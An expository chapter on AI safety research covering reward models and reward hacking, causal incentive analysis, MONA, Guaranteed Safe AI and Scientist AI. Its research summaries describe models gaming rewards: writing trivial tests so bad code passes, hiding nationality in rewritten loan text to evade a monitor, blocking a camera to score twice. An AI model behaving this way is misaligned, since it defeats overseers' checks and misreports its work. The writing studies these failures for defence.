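A world model predicts what an action will lead to, but an agent also needs a measure of how good the result is. Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score and learns its scores from people's choices between two answers. If *x* is a prompt, $y^+$ the answer a person preferred and $y^-$ the other one, training minimises

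$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)
$$

where *r* is the score and *σ* turns the difference into a probability. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high scores.

This loss rewards the network for predicting people's choices, whatever it bases the predictions on. In the test data of *ODIN* (2024), people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so length helps predict their choices. Style and flattery can help too. A language model trained on these scores may learn to pad its answers instead of improving them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises but the quality of its answers doesn't.

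### A separate head for length

ODIN assumes a causal graph in which quality and length both affect people's choices. Its reward model has two output heads, each a single layer of weights that reads the same features of the answer. One head computes a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Training fits people's choices with the sum of the two scores, and adds two penalties:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} = |\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|
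$$

Here *L* is the length of the answer, *ρ* is the correlation across a batch of answers, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the heads' weights. The first penalty makes the length score correlate with length and keeps the quality score from doing so. The second keeps the heads from relying on the same combination of features. After training, the developers discard the length head and use only $r^Q$.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and eight students who compared samples also judged answers from language models trained with the quality head to be better than other answers of the same length.

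Discarding the length head guarantees that $r^L$ doesn't affect the score, but $r^Q$ can still depend on length because both heads use the same features. The first two rows of this table come from *ODIN*, and the third follows from them.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Correct when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |
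| Share of pairs in which the longer answer scores higher | 78% | 73% |

ODIN's "quality" head picks the longer answer 73% of the time (0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × 0.546 = 0.73), still more often than people, who chose it 66% of the time.

This is compatible with a correlation near zero because each batch mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score is zero, yet the longer answer scores higher for both prompts. The preference loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't change if every score for one prompt drops by the same amount. Training can therefore satisfy the length penalty without changing how the model ranks any two answers to the same prompt.

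### When the better answer is always longer

Suppose a reward model gives each answer the score $w_q q + w_l l$, where *q* is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and *l* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. If every training pair consists of a good long answer and a bad short one, the difference in scores is always $w_q + w_l$. For a given sum, putting all the weight on quality, all of it on length, or half on each fits the data equally well, however many pairs of this kind there are.

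ODIN's penalty would not help either. It requires the quality score to be uncorrelated with length, but quality and length have identical values in these data, so the quality head could use neither.

A pair that breaks the correlation can decide between the explanations:

| Added pair | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A good short answer beats a bad long one | $w_q > w_l$ |
| A good short answer beats a bad short one | $w_q > 0$ |
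| A good long answer ties with a good short one | $w_l = 0$ |

The first pair rules out the model that scores only length, but a model with weights of 0.6 for quality and 0.4 for length would still pass. Only the tie shows that length has no value of its own.

### A causal factor and a non-causal one

ODIN's designers had to know that length was the problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which doesn't need a list of misleading features. In CausalRM's causal graph, a prompt and its answer contain causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors, such as length or style. In an ordinary reward model, both can affect the score.

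CausalRM's encoder converts the features *h* of an answer into two lists of numbers, $z^c$ for the causal factors and $z^{nc}$ for the others. The reward head receives only $z^c$. An additional head, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$. The encoder and the other heads minimise

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{nc} \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}
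$$

The two KL terms penalise the amount of information in each list. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding *h* from both lists together, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error. The adversary is trained to minimise this error, and the encoder is trained to maximise it by removing from $z^{nc}$ anything that helps predict people's choices.

The wiring guarantees that $z^{nc}$ cannot affect the score, but the losses don't ensure that length ends up there. If better answers tend to be longer, length helps predict people's choices, so the adversary's term penalizes keeping it in $z^{nc}$. The rebuilding term rewards keeping it somewhere, and the only other place is $z^c$. The causal list can therefore hold non-causal information, much like leakage in concept bottlenecks. The adversary's term doesn't prevent this because it applies only to $z^{nc}$,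 which the reward head never reads. Only the compression of $z^c$ discourages storing length there, and compression doesn't distinguish length from quality.

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation. The theorem requires data from several environments across which only the spurious factors vary, and a learned $z^c$ whose distribution is the same in every environment. CausalRM's training objective has no term that compares environments, so nothing in training enforces that the distribution of $z^c$ stays the same.

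The experiments are more encouraging. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair of answers correctly. InfoRM compresses its features without splitting them, and GoalRM trains its features to indicate whether an answer is heading towards a good result. For the last column, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of all answers in the test.

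| Reward model | Maths, same source | Maths, other sources | Dialogue | Dialogue with added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | – | 66.7% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 70.6% |

CausalRM's resistance to the added phrase is surprising because the phrase strongly predicts the preferred answer in the training data. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is preferred 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), and none of the losses marks the phrase as spurious. The resistance seems to come mostly from compression, since removing the two KL terms lowered accuracy by 24.6 points, while removing the adversary lowered it by only 3.3. Compression happened to discard this phrase, but it might keep another spurious clue.

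A test with edited answers gives better evidence about what the score represents. The researchers took correct solutions to maths problems and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. When they put the correct answer at the end of a wrong solution, CausalRM's score rose in 87% of cases. Both edits create a mismatch between the working and the answer, so a score that only penalised mismatches would have fallen in both tests.

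### Answers that differ in one attribute

Crome adds such edited pairs to the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and on the answer's causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance. Under this assumption, spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, may correlate with the causal ones but do not directly affect the reward.

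A language model first lists the causal attributes that matter for a question. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version becomes the preferred one in a new training pair. Crome also creates neutral pairs by placing two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. If Δ is the difference between the scores of the two answers, the intended loss is

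$$
-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]
$$

The second sum is smallest when tied answers get equal scores. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) classes Crome among the methods that strengthen the influence of intended attributes, not those that weaken the influence of spurious ones. But Crome's neutral pairs are also meant to weaken the influence of spurious attributes.

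On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs about chat, safety and reasoning, the best version of Crome ranked 87.8% of pairs correctly. An ordinary reward model scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons. But it did better on 21 of 23 tests that reword the input or add irrelevant material without changing its meaning.

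The neutral pairs alone can't rule out a preference for length. Suppose a reward model multiplies an answer's relevance by its length. When the question is unrelated to the answers, relevance is zero and all answers tie, as they should according to the labels. But when the answers do address the question, the longer of two equally relevant answers scores higher. To rule out such a model, some of the rewritten pairs must include an improved answer that is no longer than the original.

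Whether they do depends on the language model that writes them. If it adds a paragraph whenever it improves an answer's accuracy, it only produces more pairs in which the better answer is longer. Mistakes in tied pairs can be worse. Suppose someone asks it to shorten a good long answer without changing the content, but it also cuts some substance, so that *q* falls from 1 to 0.8. Labelling the two versions a tie implies

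$$
w_q + w_l = 0.8\,w_q
$$

and so $w_l = -0.2\,w_q$. The reward model learns to penalise length, although length made no difference to the user.

The editor's accuracy is therefore one of the design's causal assumptions. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect, but their theorem assumes ideal edits that change one causal attribute and hold the others fixed. It also assumes that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones, yet they give an example in which an answer's length, a spurious attribute, changes with its clarity, a causal one. When they replaced the editor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a strong editor, but about half of the original gain depended on having the stronger one.

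### When length or tone does matter

ODIN's designers decided in advance that length shouldn't count. Even when such a decision is right, the penalty can remove too much. Suppose an answer's value to the user is *V* = *A* + *D*, where *A* is accuracy and *D* is useful detail. Its length is *L* = *D* + *P*, where *P* is padding, and the three parts are independent with variance 1. Padding is worthless, so length has no value of its own. But *V* correlates with *L*, because detail takes space. Among weighted sums of the three parts, the closest to *V* that has no correlation with length is

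$$
V - \tfrac{1}{2}L = A + \tfrac{1}{2}D - \tfrac{1}{2}P
$$

This score gives detail half the weight it should have and penalises padding, even though padding does not affect *V*. Requiring zero correlation with length is stronger than requiring that length have no effect when the content stays the same.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse repairs of this kind in *Reward Bias Substitution*. These repairs subtract a multiple of the unwanted feature from the score. They call a repair an overcorrection if the feature is partly informative and the repair lowers the true value of the resulting answers. Changing the multiple generally can't fix an overcorrection that comes from removing real information.

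In other cases the causal graph itself is wrong, because length or tone should count. Someone reading on a phone may want two sentences, and a patient may care whether an explanation of a diagnosis is kind or blunt. Labelling the kind and blunt versions a tie would be false for that patient, and a reward model that learned the label perfectly could never score the kind one higher. The ordinary preference data might have shown that tone mattered. But a designer can't tell from the same data whether people chose longer or kinder answers for good reasons, because that depends on what they would have chosen if only the length or tone had been different.

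### What comparisons can never settle

Some ambiguity would remain even with every possible comparison and unlimited repetition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much. They consider an agent that moves through a series of states, and people who compare the total reward of complete runs. If people's choices follow the probability formula that reward models assume, the data determine the reward except for situations that can't arise and changes of the form

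$$
R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)
$$

where *s* is a state, *a* the action, *s′* the next state, *γ* the factor that discounts later rewards, and Φ any function that is equal for all starting states. The added terms cancel along a run, except for the first. Every total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

Lamparth and colleagues note that, for a language model that answers one prompt at a time, the corresponding freedom is to add any number to the scores of all answers to a prompt. This is usually harmless too, but it allowed ODIN's quality score to have no correlation with length and still be higher for longer answers to the same prompt.

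If people never made mistakes, comparisons between outcomes would reveal only how they rank them. Three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 have the same ranking as three worth 0, 1 and 10. But an agent might have to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 0.6 on the first scale and 3 on the second, so the agent should take it only on the second. Random mistakes help to determine the scale, because people make more of them when two outcomes are close in value. This works only if people make mistakes in the way the formula assumes, and Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly.

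Learning from demonstrations leaves more of the reward function undetermined, even if we know how well the demonstrator plans. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for A and 10 for B produce the same behaviour as rewards of 5 for each. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to A, its reward is 0 under the first reward function and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the environment's responses to actions change, demonstrations can leave the expected reward completely undetermined.

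### Reward models under strong optimisation

Reinforcement learning also changes which answers the reward model has to judge, because the language model moves towards answers outside the collected pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on those pairs therefore don't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

The most direct evidence on structured reward models comes from CausalRM's maths experiments, where the researchers could check the answers. With the other reward models, accuracy declined to varying degrees during training, but their scores did not reflect this. With CausalRM, scores and accuracy moved together. The language model trained with CausalRM finished with 74.0% of problems right, compared with 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

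Crome's developers tested milder pressure by having a language model write *N* answers to each prompt and each reward model pick one. When *N* was 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 28% of prompts and RRM's on 14%. When *N* was 32, which puts more pressure on the reward models, the figures were 45% and 22%. The rest were ties, so Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at both values of *N*.

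Tasks without checkable answers are harder. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps against ordinary reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Its reward scores kept rising, but its quality on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of the stories contained "galactic".

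The remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a second language model reads a sample of answers, looks for patterns that seem to raise the reward model's scores, and writes penalties for them. A third model applies the penalties to every answer.

| Task | Reward model alone: best, final | With Dynalize: best, final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69, 3.37 | 3.92, 3.80 |
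| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9, 54.8 | 62.1, 60.5 |

Baldo and colleagues also retrained a reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. Retraining didn't prevent reward hacking, and adding Dynalize still gave better results than using the retrained model alone. They didn't test ODIN, CausalRM or Crome, but the result is a warning for any design that corrects a reward model only once. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly criticizes existing remedies because they typically either require developers to know the spurious features in advance or make a single repair.

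Written criteria don't remove the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which the score kept rising after true quality had levelled off or begun to fall. Some of these models' scores on a general benchmark barely fell, possibly because the language model that judged it shared the preferences they had learned to exploit. Comparisons judged by GPT-4, including some of those for ODIN and Crome, could have the same weakness.

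Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest level, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

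Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true value of every answer in the set. In the proof, the reward model and the test answers stay the same, and the same repair can succeed or fail depending only on the language model at the start of training.

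Testers can tell the outcomes apart by training language models with and without the repair, then measuring the true quality of the new answers and every other spurious feature of concern. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this. Such a test also covers only the features that testers list, and most people would probably miss unexpected ones such as the word "galactic".

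## What can we conclude about an agent's incentives and safety from how it is divided into parts?

Repairing a reward model changes what an agent earns reward for. Designers can also keep the reward the same and change which ways of earning it count during training. To do that, they need a diagram of the whole decision problem, including the people and things the agent can affect.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse an agent's incentives using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are the quantities it should maximise, and structure nodes (often called chance nodes) are everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. Most of the nodes lie outside the network, so a missing arrow is usually a claim about the world.

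### A recommender that can change its users' tastes

Everitt and colleagues give an example of a system that picks posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing people's opinions.

Suppose the system shows a user two posts in a row, each either calm or angry. The user clicks on calm posts 50% of the time. The user clicks on angry posts 40% of the time at first, but 90% of the time once they have already seen an angry one.

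| Plan | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if tastes never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calm, angry | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Angry, calm | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Angry, angry | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Two angry posts get the most clicks, but only because the first one changes the user's tastes. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive for a variable when, under every best plan, the agent's expected utility would change if that variable responded to some other decision while everything else responded to the actual one. Here, if the user's tastes developed as they would after calm posts, two angry posts would get 0.8 clicks instead of 1.3.

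Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive for a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The path from posts through tastes to clicks meets this condition. The user's *original* tastes don't meet it because the posts can't change them. The user's mood at dinner doesn't meet it either if it has no effect on clicks, even though angry posts may well worsen it.

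As with a network's wiring, a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path doesn't establish one, because some models with that path have the incentive and others don't. For example, suppose one angry post raised the chance of a click on a later angry post only from 40% to 55%. Two angry posts would then get 0.95 clicks on average, fewer than two calm ones, so the best plan would be to show two calm posts, and there would be no incentive to change the user's tastes.

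To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The last column of the table shows these predictions, and two calm posts do best. The agent still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, as the designers intend. But if the designers train the click model on people who have already seen angry posts, it may predict a 90% chance of a click on the second angry post, and the incentive that the diagram seemed to exclude will return.

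The same diagrams can show which facts about a person an accurate predictor has an incentive to respond to. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, while gender has no effect on either. The predictor has an incentive to respond to an attribute if a directed path still runs from that attribute to the decision after we delete the observations that don't help the prediction. Such a path remains from race through high school, but not from gender. Hiding gender from the predictor would therefore make no difference, whereas hiding the high school would remove the incentive to respond to race.

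### Cutting the path in the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of repair into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political views may be. Their agent scores each action *a* by

$$
U(a,\; Z(\bar a))
$$

where *U* is the total reward, $\bar a$ is a default action and $Z(\bar a)$ is how the delicate part would have developed under that default. The action gets credit for everything it achieves except through *Z*. Designers can estimate $Z(\bar a)$ by simulating a default policy that they trust, by using a rule for how *Z* usually develops, or by freezing *Z* at its present value.

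In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it sees no value in the short way and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. It has no incentive to push anyone into the river or to pull anyone out.

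This objective is a counterfactual quantity, because it depends on what would happen if an action had some of its effects without the others. When effects stretch over more than one step, experiments can't in general identify it. Designers then need a simulator or further assumptions about the mechanisms.

Removing an incentive to change something also doesn't prevent the change. Suppose our user clicks on angry posts 60% of the time from the start. Two angry posts then get an average of 1.2 clicks even if the user's tastes never change, so the path-specific agent shows them, and the user's tastes shift anyway. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found a similar effect in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating *Z* slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations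 caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that stability seems hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut a different set of paths. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it, so training can find plans in which early steps set up a later reward hack. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits an action only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

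$$
\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^{A}
$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step *i*, *γ* discounts later rewards, and $r_i^A$ is the approval, which the overseer must give without seeing the outcome. By the path test, the agent has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

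The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In one task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by bad code that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on tests the researchers had held back. They ran each method ten times. The starting point was artificial, because they had told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

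In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without information about nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of it. The model had learned to hint at nationality in the rewritten text, for instance by describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's unfavourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, performance fell sharply after ordinary training but not after MONA, which is direct evidence that nationality influenced the ordinarily trained model's decisions.

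The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from MONA's published data and adds a small experiment in which trained classifiers supply the approval:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
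|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It mostly failed to do anything useful, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

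The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how designers construct the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten text with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The agent soon learned to encode nationality again, because the frozen copy had restored a path from the rewritten text through the later decision to the reward. An overseer who gradually learns which actions lead to high scores, and approves of them for that reason, could restore the same path without anyone updating the diagram.

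### What "no incentive" leaves open

The path test concerns the best policies for an objective, which a trained network may not follow. The network may have picked up habits or goals from its initial training on human text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, and cite Richard Ngo's warning that a network trained for the short term might still learn to optimise internally. One of their tests partly addresses this worry. They started training in the grid world from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit. A habit that never reduces the agent's immediate reward or approval might survive.

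An agent can also set up a reward hack by accident. If our user already clicks on angry posts 60% of the time, an agent that looks only one step ahead will show an angry post because it gets more clicks immediately. That post changes the user's tastes, so the next angry post gets even more clicks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say this kind of accident is why they can't prove that MONA rules out multi-step reward hacking. They argue that stumbling on a harmful plan is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right for plans that need many unlikely steps.

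Hacks that take only one step are also still possible. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

The diagram can be wrong or incomplete. Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires known causal relationships, doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and is hard to apply to relationships that change over time. Designers know some of the arrows because they choose them, such as the ones into the reward, but finding out how posts affect opinions takes research on people.

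### Do modules keep the roles their designers gave them?

Path-specific objectives and MONA change the training objective but not the network's architecture. Other designs divide the agent itself. One module predicts the outcome of each action, another scores those outcomes, and a planner picks the action with the highest score. This division is appealing because people could inspect the goals separately or replace them.

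Wiring an agent so that a world model feeds a separate goal module doesn't ensure that the world model only predicts outcomes. Suppose training rewards only good choices. The world model could then output how good each outcome is instead of what it will be, and the goal module could pass that number on. The agent would make the same choices. But if a designer later installed a safer goal module, the world model would still encode the old goals.

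Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes beyond networks, because we can't separate an agent's goals from its way of planning using its behaviour alone. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and act from habit. Picking the simplest explanation isn't enough to settle which is right. Turning "prefers tea, chooses the best" into "prefers coffee, chooses the worst" only requires reversing two signs, so the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first.

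For a modular agent, one remedy is to fix the planner by hand so that it always takes the highest-scoring action. This rules out the reversed explanation, but the prediction module can still encode the goals unless its outputs have to match recorded outcomes. The same remedy is risky when the aim is to learn what people want, because people don't always choose well, and assuming that they do means interpreting their mistakes as goals.

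Modules that have the same inputs may also not divide the work at all. Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built artificial tasks from known sets of rules to measure whether each module specialised in a rule and whether training left some modules unused. Specialisation improved performance considerably when a task had many rules, but not when it had few. Standard modular systems were often sub-optimal, so having separate modules was not enough to produce the best division of labour.

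Csordás and colleagues (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, test a trained network for specialisation. They freeze its weights and train a mask that removes every weight not needed for some subtask. They then invert the mask, keeping only the weights it had removed. If these weights can still perform the other subtasks but fail at this one, the subtask has its own part of the network. A designer could use this method to test whether the "goal" module is the only place that holds goals. Interchange interventions would add evidence about what the module represents.

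A hidden bypass, like those in three of the networks that Khanzadeh and colleagues audited, can also leave a named module with no effect. The researchers knew about those bypasses, but someone auditing a large agent usually wouldn't know whether it had any.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that don't rely on the agent's internal parts and can treat the AI system as a black box. These approaches surround the system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

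They argue that testing cannot provide comparable assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

If the proof is correct, the system meets the specification *in the world model*. Whether it does so in the world depends on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports a probability of at least

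$$
(1-\varepsilon)^n
$$

that the system will meet the specification. For 1,000 steps, an *ε* of one in a thousand gives only 37%, while one in a million gives 99.9%. The value of *ε* has to come from evidence about the world. AI systems have become much better at producing computer-checked proofs since 2024, so the proof may no longer be the hardest part.

The specification needs evidence too. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide. A specification at one of the middle levels states rules in logic but uses neural networks to recognise the things those rules refer to. A verifier could then prove that a robot never takes an action its network classes as harmful. If the network has learned a shortcut, like the car software that reports a red light when it detects a pedestrian, the proof is still valid but doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids harm.

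Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for a whole range of human behaviour, and the guarantee will weaken accordingly. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

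The second reply is the weakest. A dangerous AI only needs to model one working plan accurately, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The third reply is right, and useful in practice because other people can check an assumption once it is written down. The approach looks most promising where engineers already have good models, as they do for aircraft controllers, and least promising for a chatbot whose advice affects people in many different ways.

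### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a question-answering system called "Scientist AI". The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but would have very little ability to act and no goals. One part, a world model, would propose causal theories that explain the available data. The other, an inference machine, would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. People could use the system for research, or to block another AI's actions when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

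Some of the safety argument follows from the design. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. It learns from a fixed set of data, so training never rewards an answer for its effect on the world.

The argument also requires each question to have only one right answer, because if there were several, a hidden goal could influence which one the system gives. Predictions that affect what they predict can have more than one. Suppose that when the system announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and 90% of such banks fail. When it announces 5%, customers stay calm and 5% fail. Both forecasts are accurate. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast, which has one right answer. This works only if what the system has learned is consistent with nobody seeing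 the forecast. If the system gives that possibility a probability of zero, any answer fits.

Even then, a trained network only approximates the correct probability. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to improve the approximation. Testing is needed to find out how large the remaining errors are and whether they are biased in a particular direction.

A system trained on text could learn to predict what people would write instead of what is true. Bengio and colleagues want it to treat the truth of a statement as a hidden variable, one of several causes of somebody's writing it. Its honesty then depends on whether it identifies that variable correctly. If everyone who writes about a subject shares the same mistake, "this is true" and "people believe this" explain the texts equally well. They hope that a preference for compact theories, together with data from changing conditions,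 will distinguish these explanations. Either could help, but the preference for compact theories is an assumption about the world.

They also discuss alignment researcher Paul Christiano's objection that some of the theories that fit the data might have hidden goals of their own. They consider this unlikely but say it needs more research. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. To guard against this, they propose having a second copy of the system screen questions and answers for harm, supported by laws and treaties because they don't think technical measures are enough.

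Work on the proposal has since moved towards formal proof. In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero released "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor", a paper by a team led by Yoshua Bengio. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper provides a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the central component as a predictor that is never trained to act in the world. A proof about such a predictor applies to any network that meets its assumptions, but developers would still have to show that a particular network meets them. The overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, treats each ingredient of agency as a matter of degree, so a safety case also has to establish how low each must be.

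### Does structure cost too much?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which use growing computing power have, in the long run, beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Some of the results for biological wiring and Hamiltonian networks fit this pattern. If structured agents are weaker, developers under competitive pressure may not use them, however safe they are.

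MONA has a drawback of this kind. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, once made a move that baffled expert observers and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because the overseer would not have approved of it. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, where developers can still detect and correct most reward hacks.

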